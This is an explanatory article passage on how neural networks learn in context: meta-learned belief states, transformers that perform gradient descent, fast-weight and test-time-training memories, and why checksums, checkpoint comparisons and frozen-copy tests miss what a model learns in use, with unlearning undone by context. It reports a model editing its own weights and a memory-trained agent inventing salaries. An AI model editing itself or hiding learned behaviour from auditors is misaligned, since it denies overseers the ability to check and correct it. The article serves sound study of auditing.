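Training barely changed state dissimilarity on the slot machines. It fell from 0.036 to 0.023 in the table's example and rose from 0.028 to 0.040 on a second pair of win-or-lose machines. The researchers attributed this to a *reservoir effect*. A large recurrent network with random weights will usually map each input history to a different state, so its state encodes the whole history in scrambled form, and a flexible enough φ can recover the counts from it. The untrained network doesn't use the counts, though. Only output dissimilarity shows this, and it fell from 0.114 to 0.002 with training.

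The prediction tasks are less of a problem, since state dissimilarity fell by a factor of 11 in the coin example. But the slot machine results are a reason for caution when interpreting a decoder trained on a state. If the decoder finds a fact, the fact can be recovered from the state, but that alone is no reason to think the network acts on it.

A reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper for the NeurIPS conference worried that φ was so flexible that it might produce low output dissimilarity by itself. The results for untrained networks address much of this worry, because their output dissimilarity stayed high even with an equally flexible φ.

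Other objections are harder to answer. Another reviewer noted that success on a two-armed slot machine after 100 million trials is weak evidence about complex agents, and that in chess or Go, choosing a move is not simple even when the state is known. The conference's meta-reviewer raised a similar objection with Mikulik and colleagues, and doubted that analytically solvable tasks resemble important problems. The researchers acknowledge that in harder tasks training may not reach the optimal policy, or the network may be unable to represent it. They also say that the main difficulty in scaling up is generating test histories that cover enough of what an agent might experience.

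Another reviewer objected that the tests all came from the training distribution, and guessed that the remaining differences in representation would matter on new tasks. Five years later, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) found some support for that guess in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability*. They repeated the simulation test on six kinds of task, including slot machines whose payout rates change over time. In the Tiger task, an agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen for an unreliable hint, for a penalty of 1.

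Standard meta-trained agents earned near-optimal returns on most of these tasks, but their recurrent layers stayed far from the shortest sufficient summary. On the ordinary slot machines, untrained recurrent layers again did well on state similarity alone. Kuo and colleagues then built an agent whose recurrent part learns only to predict the next observation and reward. It passes a summary through a narrow layer to a separate network that chooses actions. That layer came closer to the Bayesian beliefs than the matching layer of a standard agent. On a version where the tiger moves, they trained both agents with 70 per cent accurate hints and tested them with 80 per cent accurate ones. The new agent averaged −15.9 and the standard one −25.6.

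The two agents differed in their training as well as in what they represented, so the result can't prove that the tidier representation caused the better score. The new agent's recurrent layer, whose state it carries from step to step, also remained far from the shortest summary. An inspector who read the narrow layer would see everything the action-choosing network receives at that moment, but might miss leftover information in the recurrent layer that will affect later actions.

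### Gradient descent as attention

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a specific learning rule for transformers. It starts with linear regression. Each task has a new hidden matrix W, and the context contains N examples (x_i, y_i) that follow y = Wx. The network has to predict y for a new x.

A programmer could solve this by starting at W = 0 and using gradient descent to reduce the average squared error:

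L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

The first step, with learning rate η, gives

W₁ = (η/N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ

and the prediction for the new x is

W₁ x = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x)

This is a linear attention layer. Each x_i serves as a key, each y_i times η/N as a value, and the new x as the query. W₁ is the fast weight matrix that plain summation would build. The previous section treated each write as a gradient step, but here one layer takes one step on all the examples together. The learning rate is part of the slow weights, so the outer loop can tune it.

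A second step needs a second layer. The first layer subtracts from each y_i the part that W₁ already explains and leaves the remainder, y_i − W₁ x_i, in that example's token, instead of passing W₁ upwards. Fitting the remainders from zero has the same effect as continuing from W₁, so the next layer can repeat the same operation.

Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (−0.5, −1), η is 1, and the network has to predict y for x = 0.8. The correct answer is 1.6.

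| | y left at x = 1 | y left at x = −0.5 | Weight learned so far | Prediction for x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.75 | −0.375 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| After layer 2 | 0.281 | −0.141 | 1.719 | 1.375 |

The second layer's keys still come from x (1 and −0.5), but its values come from the remainders 0.75 and −0.375 instead of the original answers. Someone who found these remainders without knowing the rule would misread what the context contained, much as they would with the corrected values in a delta-rule memory.

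#### Does training find this solution?

The construction only proves that a transformer could learn this way. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, with ten examples of ten numbers each. Its error matched that of one gradient step, even on inputs from a different range than in training. Different sets of slow weights can give the same outputs, because scaling one matrix up and another down can cancel out. After correcting for this, the researchers found that the trained weights matched their construction, which is much stronger evidence than matching outputs.

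"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" describes parallel work on the same hypothesis by Akyürek and colleagues, who built a gradient step with weight decay from a chain of transformer layers and found that trained transformers performed as well as models fitted by gradient descent. According to the paper, however, it isn't clear whether training ever finds the weights used in that construction.

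Plain gradient descent describes deeper networks less well. The deeper networks of von Oswald and colleagues outperformed it because they also transformed the x values in a way that corrects for uneven curvature in the loss. *Curvature* here means how quickly the slope changes as W moves. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) goes further and claims that transformers can converge as fast as second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the example above, each gradient step leaves 37.5 per cent of the previous error, so four steps leave about 2 per cent of the original error. A second-order method that squares the remaining fraction at each step would go from 37.5 per cent to 14, then 2, then 0.04. The paper tracks this progress in a trained transformer by fitting a separate readout to each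 layer, which gives a prediction at every depth.

Even on linear regression, the best-understood case, researchers disagree about which algorithm the network uses, although they agree that it fits a linear model to its context.

The Bayesian account describes what an ideal learner must remember but not how it computes its answer, so it doesn't settle this question. In the example, the data contain no noise, so one pair is enough to determine that the weight is 2. A Bayesian learner would answer 1.6 straight away, while one attention layer answers 1.0. This doesn't contradict the theory of Ortega and colleagues, because the theory assumes a network that can represent the best predictor, and a single linear attention layer can't. With enough layers, a network could approach the Bayesian answer by taking gradient steps, and both accounts would then be true of it.

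### Do large language models learn this way?

von Oswald and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence learn from their context by gradient descent on a loss that they construct from the context itself. They call the resulting networks *mesa-optimizers*, a term for trained systems that run an optimisation process of their own. If this were true of language models, the loss would be a natural thing for an inspector to look for, because it would define what the model treats as an error.

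The evidence for it comes from much simpler networks. The attention layers in the construction have no softmax, and each token in the basic experiments holds an x and its y together, whereas ordinary text spreads a question and its answer over many tokens. The researchers offer evidence that trained transformers first gather such pieces into a suitable format and then learn from them in later layers. They still expect their findings to explain "only ... a limited part of a complex process".

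Another known mechanism is the *induction head*, an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Researchers have linked it to in-context learning, and copying doesn't look much like regression. Von Oswald's group argues that it could be a special case of gradient descent. That may well be right mathematically, but the more broadly "gradient descent" is defined, the less an inspector can learn from the term about what is in the state.

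*An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether plain self-attention suits in-context learning in general tasks. It also cites proofs that transformers can implement least squares, ridge regression and Lasso, three standard ways to fit a linear model. A transformer's ability to run gradient descent is therefore weak evidence that it does, since it could also run several other procedures that would give similar answers on easy problems.

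The construction makes one prediction that someone could test on a language model without looking inside it. A gradient step on all the examples sums their contributions, so their order doesn't matter. If shuffling the examples in the prompt changes the model's answer, the model isn't taking that step. It could instead be taking one step per example, as the delta rule does, in which case order matters. But shuffling, the easiest test, can't rule out this version of the hypothesis, so its defenders would need to show which steps the model takes, in what order and on what loss.

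### What an inspector could do with a known rule

In the regression networks, the rule makes the state completely readable. An inspector who has the context tokens and the learning rate can add up the products y_i x_iᵀ, find that the layer has learned a weight of 1.25, and predict its answer to every future query, including the answers it will get wrong. In the slot machine networks, the inspector can work out from the task which counts the network should keep, train φ on histories where the counts are known, and then use φ to read the counts from a state whose history is unknown. φ has to be trained on the same network, since another training run may produce a network that arranges its state differently.

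Both procedures need information that nobody has for a large language model. The Bayesian one needs the family of tasks, specified precisely enough to derive the sufficient statistics. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, that family is whatever processes produced the text, so there is no optimal player to compare the model with. The gradient descent procedure requires knowing which activations play the roles of x and y, and what the loss is. Researchers could supply those for regression because they had designed the task. Which rule a language model uses is still a hypothesis, and anyone reading its state has to start from the stored numbers without a derived list of what they should mean.

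## Which systems learn this way today, and how long does the learning last?

Released models store lifetime learning in the same places as the small networks of the last section, on a much larger scale. How much this learning matters depends mainly on how long it lasts. If it disappears when the conversation ends, it can affect only that conversation, and the next user gets the model that the developer tested. If it lasts for months, the model in use can become very different from the tested one without any change to its slow weights.

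### Caches and matrices in public models

*Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes reading a long text as a continual-learning problem: the model must take in new associations without damaging old ones. A key-value cache avoids the damage but grows with the text, while a fixed-size matrix has to overwrite old associations.

Several developers now combine matrix layers and attention layers in one model. Qwen3.5, an open model family from Alibaba, repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer. Only the attention layers need a cache, so the cache is about a quarter of the size it would be if every layer used attention. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, reports that a one-to-one mix wasted memory on the cache, while seven matrix layers to each attention layer hurt recall.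 It also reports that perplexity rose about 82-fold without the attention layers and more than 35,000-fold without the matrix layers. Part of that gap is because there are three times as many matrix layers, but the model clearly relies on them for much of its processing of the text.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model that keeps the same three-to-one pattern. To test the pattern, the team compared three 25-billion-parameter models. The one with Gated DeltaNet layers averaged 53.8 per cent over nine benchmarks, against 49.9 for full attention throughout and 51.2 for a mix that included attention layers limited to the last 128 tokens. The team cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate which component caused each gain, but the results suggest that developers have reasons other than efficiency to use a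 matrix state. They keep every fourth layer as attention because it can look up individual tokens, which a fixed-size store can't reproduce exactly.

The two stores also differ in how information can be removed from them. *TokenGate* (2026) describes a method that saves memory by discarding less important tokens from the prompt. In Qwen3.5-2B, the method could delete those tokens from the cache, but it had to build the matrices from the full prompt, because a matrix has no separate part for each token. To make the model forget one sentence, an operator would normally have to rebuild the matrices from a text that leaves it out.

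The largest public example is Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced in July with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of one million tokens. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, three of every four attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the variant with a separate decay for each key entry. The blogger codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, describes the store as one 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, per attention head (one of several parallel units within a layer). An ordinary cache with keys and values of 128 entries each would need 256 million numbers per head to hold a million tokens.

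*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines four public families of hybrids, ranging from 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. Two of them, Nemotron-H and Zamba2, use Mamba-2 for their recurrent layers. RWKV-7, a recurrent design, also keeps a matrix, but each token adds two outer products to it instead of one (Young, 2026, *WriteSAE*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer designs of their largest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models keep a matrix state too.

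### Inside a test-time-training layer

Test-time training replaces the matrix with a small neural network and updates its weights with gradient steps while the model reads. Titans, which Google Research introduced at the end of 2024, changes its weights more when the text is surprising and lets old content decay. LaCT, short for large-chunk test-time training, saves computation by making one update for thousands of tokens.

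Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Test-Time Training*, set out how a LaCT layer works. Its memory is a network with three matrices of fast weights:

f_W(x) = W₁ [SiLU(W₀ x) ⊙ (W₂ x)]

SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers and suppresses negative ones, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer then works through a text as follows:

1. **Chunk.** The model splits the text into blocks of 4,096 tokens. For each token, the slow weights compute a query, a key k, a value v and a step size.
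2. **Associative loss.** At the end of a chunk, the layer computes −f_W(k)·v for every token in it and adds up the results, weighted by step size. The loss is low when the memory returns something large in the direction of v for the key k.
3. **Update.** The layer computes the gradient of this loss with respect to all three matrices and changes them once for the whole chunk.
4. **Read.** Tokens in the next chunk send their queries through the changed network, and f_W(q) is the answer. Reading doesn't change the weights.

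The memory never contains the chunk that the model is currently reading. Ordinary attention over the last 4,096 tokens covers that chunk. A text of 32,768 tokens has eight chunks but needs only seven updates, because the model doesn't read the memory after the last chunk.

For a small example, suppose that each matrix is a single number, with W₀ = W₂ = 1 and W₁ = 0.5, and that the layer has to store the value 2 under the key 1. At first the memory returns 0.37. One plain gradient step of size 0.1 changes W₀ to 1.09, W₂ to 1.07 and W₁ to 0.65, and the memory then returns 0.57. Repeated steps would eventually carry the answer past 2, as they do with plain summation. (LaCT's language models also rescale the rows of their matrices, which limits the growth.)

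Unlike a plain-sum write, the write in this example changed three matrices, and the change to each depended on the other two. The optimiser that makes the updates also carries running totals from chunk to chunk. Cai and colleagues count these totals as part of the complete state, so a copy of the fast weights alone would not be enough to continue the run.

In LaCT each layer has a private memory, but in another design all layers write to and read from a shared one, so an early layer can use what a late layer stored in the previous chunk. Blocking reads across layers in a trained model with this design made it perform worse. Someone inspecting such a model can't assume that the memory a layer reads holds only what that layer wrote.

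#### How much these layers remember

With the shared memory, a model with 760 million parameters scored 27.9 per cent on RULER, a set of retrieval tests on long texts. That is a low score, but it was the best among the fixed-state models compared, and 2.1 points above the same design with private memories.

Cho, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *MoNe*, report far better recall on three RULER tasks. They attached a LaCT-type memory to a frozen transformer with half a billion parameters and updated it every 512 tokens. The system found a single hidden item in 128,000 tokens of text 96 per cent of the time. The same transformer with the text in its prompt found it 28 per cent of the time, but that text was four times longer than its training had covered. At 32,000 tokens, which was within its training range, the transformer alone scored 94 per cent and the system with the memory scored 100.

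Differences in training may explain much of the contrast. Cho and colleagues trained the slow parameters of their memory to answer questions about a text, while Cai and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next token. Kim and Kothari (2026) studied this choice in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*. They gave models a stream of events from a text game, such as someone moving a key from the pantry to the bedroom, and asked about an event only after at least 4,096 more tokens and 16 more changes to the game. Each question ran on a temporary copy of the state, so it did not affect the main run. Training on these questions raised LaCT's score on BABILong, a separate test of reasoning over long texts, from 25.6 to 31.1 per cent. Kim and Kothari caution that some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions rather than from the delay.

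Updating a model's weights with gradient steps as it reads doesn't guarantee a usable memory. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), researchers updated a model's weights on a whole document and then let it answer with only the last 2,000 tokens in view. On every task it scored within two points of the same model without the updates. In a separate test with 100 new facts, the model recalled 80 per cent when they were in its prompt and 30 per cent when they were only in its weights.

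### Notes between sessions

Agents that work over many sessions usually rely on saved text instead. Coding agents load instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session, and some chat assistants condense old conversations into a profile of the user. Other systems keep a larger store and search it when a question arrives. *Select-TTT* (2026) describes all of these as stored outside the model's parameters, and says the system chooses what to read when it answers, typically by similarity to the question.

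A note has no effect until the system puts it in the context, where the model turns it into activations like any other text. An agent can therefore learn something on Monday and act on it on Friday, even though its network state was lost in between. The table compares this method with the others.

| Store | Size as text grows | When it is erased | Can a person read it directly? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
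| Key-value cache | Grows with every token | When the operator drops the saved copy | No, but each column belongs to a known token | Standard transformers |
| Matrix state | Fixed, though saved copies add up | At the start of a new text; saved copies last until the operator drops them | No | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Kimi K3, RWKV-7, Mamba-2 |
| Test-time-training memory | Fixed | Between texts in LaCT; MoNe can keep it | No | Titans, LaCT, MoNe |
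| Written notes | Grows with what the agent saves | When a person or the agent deletes them | Yes | Instruction files, user profiles |
| Changed slow weights | Fixed | Only when someone restores an older copy | No | Research systems, described below |

### Resets, saved copies and fading

Most fast-weight layers lose their content between texts. Cai and colleagues state that theirs "reset to their learned initialization between sequences", so the matrices return to the starting values learned in the outer loop. Gated DeltaNet and KDA normally start each new text from an empty matrix.

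In commercial use, however, a text may span many requests. A coding agent sends its whole history again each time it asks the model for the next action, so operators save the state and reload it to avoid processing the history again. The system can cut a saved cache back to any token, but it can't do this with a matrix, so the operator needs a copy saved at exactly the right point. Saving a copy after every token would make storage grow with the length of the text, which the matrix was supposed to avoid. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the serving software vLLM instead saves K3's matrices every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Serving systems can move saved states from the graphics chip to ordinary memory and then to disk.

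Kimi reports that over 90 per cent of lookups in coding work find a saved state, and charges $0.30 instead of $3.00 per million input tokens when they do. So in coding, the model mostly continues from a saved state instead of processing the input again. Operators already have snapshots of this state, although they keep them to save money.

Reloading doesn't move learning from one user to another, because the software reuses the longest saved stretch that matches the start of the new request token for token. Two users whose requests open with the same instructions could share a state, but it would contain only those instructions, and rereading them would produce the same state. Continuity also depends on the text itself. According to Kimi's advice to developers, K3 was trained with its earlier reasoning always in the context, and if the surrounding software leaves out some of that reasoning,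 the quality of its output "may become highly unstable".

An operator who has the full text can recompute a lost state from it and the slow weights. MoNe would allow an operator to keep the memory without the text. Cho and colleagues at Qualcomm say that a finished memory can answer many questions and take in new text later without going back over the old. They have in mind uses such as a phone assistant that knows its owner's history. If the phone deleted the history and kept the memory, no one could rebuild the memory or check it against its source. Their experiments don't go that far, since each test uses a single long text.

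*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model read four million tokens from each of six collections in turn, including mathematics problems, court documents, medical papers and patents. Its slow weights were frozen, and it kept its fast weights from one collection to the next. After reading each collection, the model predicted that kind of text better, but it often lost these gains after reading later collections.

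Stored content can also fade within a single text. An old association keeps 37 per cent of its strength through a million tokens only if the decay gate averages about 0.999999. Kim and Kothari found that DeltaNet answered only 4.8 per cent of BABILong questions correctly at 8,000 tokens when trained on the event stream alone, and 9.6 per cent when trained with delayed questions.

### When the slow weights themselves change

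Some test-time-training designs write into layers that would otherwise hold slow weights. One of them, TTT-E2E, as Cai and colleagues describe it, updates the feed-forward weights (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time) in selected layers to improve its prediction of the next token. *Select-TTT* applies a related method to Qwen3-4B, a model that had already finished its ordinary training. Whether the changed weights are state therefore depends on what the next session starts from, not on their file names. If it starts from the trained values, the changes were state. If it starts from the changed values, and so does everyone else's session, the developer has a new, untested model. A memory that one user keeps for a year falls between the two, although deleting it would still bring back the tested model.

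*Route to Remember* (2026) compared training an agent's weights on each session as it ended with retrieving text from old sessions. The weights did better on recent material, but retrieval overtook them after roughly twenty sessions. The researchers suggest using weights for recent sessions and text for older ones. When asked about things the sessions had never mentioned, the trained model sometimes made up exact salaries and body weights, and its answers to the same question changed over time. The researchers write, "Absence is not inspectable in weights." Someone reading a notes file could see that it contained no salary.

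Models can also edit their own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on work by Fan, Liu and colleagues, who gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and a set of graded mathematics problems. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Smaller models either changed nothing or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build up. The researchers want a person to approve each model made this way, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

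As of late November 2026, no frontier developer had publicly described a product whose slow weights keep learning from the people who use it. One reason is that operators save money by processing many users' requests together on one shared copy of the weights, and they would lose much of that saving if each user had a different copy. Developers can still train a new version on records of past use, but everyone shares that version's weights too, and developers can test it before release. Lifetime learning in the largest publicly available models is therefore stored in their state, or in notes that are later loaded back into it as text.

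## Why does an audit of the weights miss what was learned in use?

Most established checks on a model examine its slow weights or run a copy whose slow weights can't change. These checks suit a system that stops learning when training ends. If a system keeps learning in its activations or fast weights, the results still correctly describe the system that training produced, but they leave out what it has learned since.

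### What the usual checks establish

The table lists five kinds of *weight-level audit*. The last column gives each audit's result for the two slot machine agents, which had identical weights but had learned to prefer different machines, A and B.

| Check | What the auditor does | What it establishes | Result for the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum and version control | Computes a short code from the weight file and compares it with the code of the approved version | The model in use has the approved weights | Both codes match |
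| Comparison of checkpoints | Subtracts one saved set of weights from another, or compares the activations they produce on the same text | What training changed between the two saves | No difference |
| Decomposition of parameters | Splits the weight matrices into parts that each do one job | Which procedures the model can carry out | Both agents count wins and losses and pick the higher estimate |
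| Unlearning | Changes the weights so that the model loses some piece of its training | The weights alone no longer supply that piece | Removing a trained habit would not remove either preference |
| Tests on a frozen copy | Runs the model on chosen inputs before release | How the model behaves after those inputs | No preference for either machine |

A checksum changes if even one bit of the weights file changes, so a match is very strong evidence that nobody has altered or swapped the weights. But what the model learns in use is held in its state, which isn't in the file, so changes to the state don't affect the checksum.

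Decomposing the weights reveals the most about the learner. Von Oswald's group did this on a small scale by matching the weights of a trained attention layer to a step of gradient descent. An auditor with such a match knows what the layer would learn from any set of examples, but not which examples it has been given.

Testing a frozen copy is the only one of the five that involves the state, because running a model creates one. A tester who holds a fifty-turn conversation with a model finds out how it behaves after that conversation. Release tests therefore cover some lifetime learning, but only the kinds testers thought to bring about. An agent that loads a note saying machine A pays better will choose A, and a tester who ran it without the note would not have predicted this. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations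 Break* (2026), tests of a frozen model stay valid until the developer's next update, and an assistant that remembers old chats is only looking things up. That is true of the weights, but a loaded note can change behavior without changing them.

### The argument in steps

The reason these checks miss lifetime learning follows from the pair of functions f_w and g_w that describe a network with memory:

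1. What the network does next depends on its slow weights w, its state s and its current input x.
2. A weight-level audit examines w, sometimes together with a few states that the auditor has produced.
3. Two copies with the same w and different s can respond differently to the same x.
4. The audit gives the same result for both copies, so the auditor can't tell from it which response to expect from which copy.
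5. The weights do fix the update rule g_w, so the audit constrains how the system learns and leaves open what it has learned.

Even if the third step is true, the audit would miss very little if f_w barely depended on the state. In the slot machine agents, the state determines which machine they choose, since nothing else distinguishes the machines. Experiments are needed to measure how much the state affects the outputs of large language models.

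The constraint in the fifth step can be useful to an auditor. Suppose machine A pays 60 per cent of the time and machine B 40 per cent, and the agent's first pull, on A, loses. Its estimate for A falls to 1/3 and stays there until it tries A again. Its estimate for B starts at 1/2 and settles near 0.4 as the agent keeps playing B. Unless early losses also bring B's estimate down to 1/3, the agent will never go back to A, the better machine. An auditor could discover this flaw from w alone, before anyone used the agent. But w doesn't record how a particular copy's first pulls went, so the auditor can't tell from w whether that copy is stuck on the worse machine.

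Some facts about the weights hold for every state. In a fast weight layer, the value that a token writes is W_V x. If W_V maps some direction of x to zero, no text can write anything along that direction into that layer's memory, though another layer might still store it. An auditor who found enough such facts might not need to see the state.

### Could an auditor cover every state?

The best objection to the argument is that a complete analysis of the weights would already cover anything the system learned in use. Every state comes from applying g_w to a starting state and a series of inputs, so the weights also determine which states the network can reach. Someone who analysed w completely would know every state that could arise and what the network would do in each one.

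The objection holds for the two-machine agent. Its state is only four counts, so it can reach at most 10,626 states over 20 pulls and at most about 4.6 million over 100. An ordinary laptop could compute the agent's next choice in all of them. If an unacceptable choice appeared in none of the 4.6 million, nobody would need to look inside any copy of the agent to rule it out.

If the choice appeared in some states and not in others, the auditor would have to know which state a copy was in. Both (3, 1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 3, 1) are on the list of reachable states, but the auditor can't tell from the list which of them belongs to copy 1. So with a complete analysis of the weights, an auditor can tell whether the system could ever do something, but can tell whether this copy will do it only if the answer is the same in every reachable state.

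The list gets much longer if a trained network also stores the order of results, as Mikulik and colleagues suspected theirs did. Each pull has four possible outcomes (two machines, win or lose), so 20 pulls have 4²⁰ possible histories, over a trillion, but only 1,771 possible sets of counts. To use the shorter list, an auditor would first have to show that the order never affects the network's choices enough to matter.

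#### Why the list is out of reach for a large model

A state of fixed size can take only a finite number of values, though that number can be very large. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits each can be in at most 2^(kD) states. For just one of Kimi K3's 128 × 128 matrices, with 16 bits per entry, the limit is 2^262,144, a number with about 79,000 digits.

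Most of those states will never occur, because a state can occur only if some text produces it. But listing the texts is no easier. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows around 10⁵¹ different texts of only ten tokens.

In standard transformers, different texts almost certainly lead to different states, so an auditor can't count on many texts leading to the same state, the way many orders of wins and losses lead to the same four counts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts give different activations at the last token with probability one. The activations depend so smoothly on the weights that, for any two texts, the weights that would give both the same activations form a set with no volume, as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Random starting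 weights have zero probability of falling in that set, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it. They also compared the activations for 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in six language models and found no two the same.

This is weaker than it may sound, because two states can differ in their numbers and still lead to the same behaviour. A model may therefore have far fewer behaviours than states. The proof also covers only standard transformers. A fast weight matrix can come out identical after different texts, as the two-by-two example showed. An auditor would solve the whole problem by sorting a large model's states into a manageable number of groups, each containing states that lead to the same behaviour. The counts provide such a grouping for the slot machine agent, but large language models have no known equivalent.

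#### Proving a property without a list

An auditor could try to prove that no input leads to some unwanted output, without testing every input. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied an idealised transformer in which each position draws on exactly one other position, and proved that deciding whether any input produces a positive output is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that the memory a general method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. Deciding whether two such transformers always give the same answer is equally hard.

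The audit is difficult because a small transformer can count very high. Researchers have described a family of transformers, numbered by n, whose size grows only polynomially with n. The shortest input that gets a positive output has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is about 10⁷⁷ for n = 8. An auditor who tried every shorter input would get only negative outputs and might reasonably conclude that a positive one was impossible.

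Real models accept texts of limited length, which makes the problem easier, but it can still be hard. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) covers a related class of transformers for which the problem is undecidable when input length is unlimited, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. With a limit on input length, the problem becomes NP-complete, so a program can answer it correctly in every case, but no known program is always fast.

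These results all concern the worst case. Bergsträßer and colleagues relied on transformers built to hold enormous counters, and a model produced by ordinary training might be much easier to analyse. They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't hold such counters. Researchers have spent a decade developing verification tools for simpler feed-forward networks and compare them in an annual competition, but Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers remain "largely out of reach". The practical reply to the objection is that nobody can carry out a complete analysis of a particular large model, although nobody has proved it impossible.

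Even a complete audit of a model's weights could fail to reveal what the model will compute in use. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function given the right prompt. Auditing that transformer's weights would be like inspecting a computer's processor. The audit could confirm that the machine runs programs correctly but not reveal which program someone had loaded. The proof doesn't show that any trained language model is such a transformer. But language models that follow written instructions also take on tasks from their context, and the more tasks a model can take on this way, the less an auditor can rule out by studying its weights.

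The weights also don't affect which inputs people send. An operator who kept all the inputs could replay them to find a copy's actual state, but would then be auditing the state rather than the weights.

### Learning that does change the weights

Finding out what a system has learned is much easier if the learning changed its weights and someone kept the old ones. *Fine-tuning* is extra training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could discover what a model had been fine-tuned for without seeing the fine-tuning data. They used 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts about subjects such as baking cakes. Others had learned to give risky financial advice, or to hide a secret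 word in a guessing game. One had learned a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

The method works as follows:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample, subtract the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
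3. Insert the average difference into a short prompt and see which words the model predicts. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".
4. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests. When the researchers asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it brought in coffee for cat lovers.

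The researchers gave the results of the last two steps to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent had to state the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could send 50 prompts but did not have those results. Grades of 4 and above required specific details. The agent with the results reached them for 30 per cent of the models, and the agent without them for 1 per cent.

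The traces are probably clear because the fine-tuning was narrow. Each model's fine-tuning examples all shared one theme, so the model could reduce its error by always favouring that theme. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activations along the direction of the difference with the original model's, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left few traces or none. So the method is very good at detecting the effects of narrow fine-tuning, but it does not detect everything that training puts into weights.

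An audit that compares versions of a model from before and after learning would detect nothing the model had learned in use, because that learning leaves the weights unchanged. If an auditor ran both versions on the same ordinary text from a blank state, their activations would match.

An operator with a saved copy of the state could try comparing two states instead of two sets of weights, by running the model once from the blank state and once from the saved one and subtracting the results. The findings for fine-tuned models are a poor guide to whether this would work, because each model in the experiments on mixing data trained on 40,000 examples that all pushed in the same direction, whereas a model in use can pick up a fact from one sentence.

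### Knowledge that comes back through the context

Unlearning began as a way for people to withdraw their data from a trained model for privacy reasons. Developers later hoped to use it to remove dangerous knowledge, reasoning that a model couldn't misuse knowledge it didn't have. In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued that this reasoning doesn't account for in-context learning.

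The paper's example is a model that knows what cats are and what "big", "striped" and "gallops" mean. It defines a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. The developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still knows "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras, so a user can restore the concept in one line by explaining that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The researchers call this *ununlearning*. They argue that no removal method can do better than a model that never saw the forbidden material, and a user can tell that model about it too. They conclude that developers would also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. The paper includes no experiments.

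A year later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to this ideal case in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text about dual-use biology (knowledge with both medical and harmful uses) out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The effect was unusually durable. The models still knew little about the subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

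The researchers then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed the knowledge from the weights but had not affected the models' ability to use the same knowledge when they read it.

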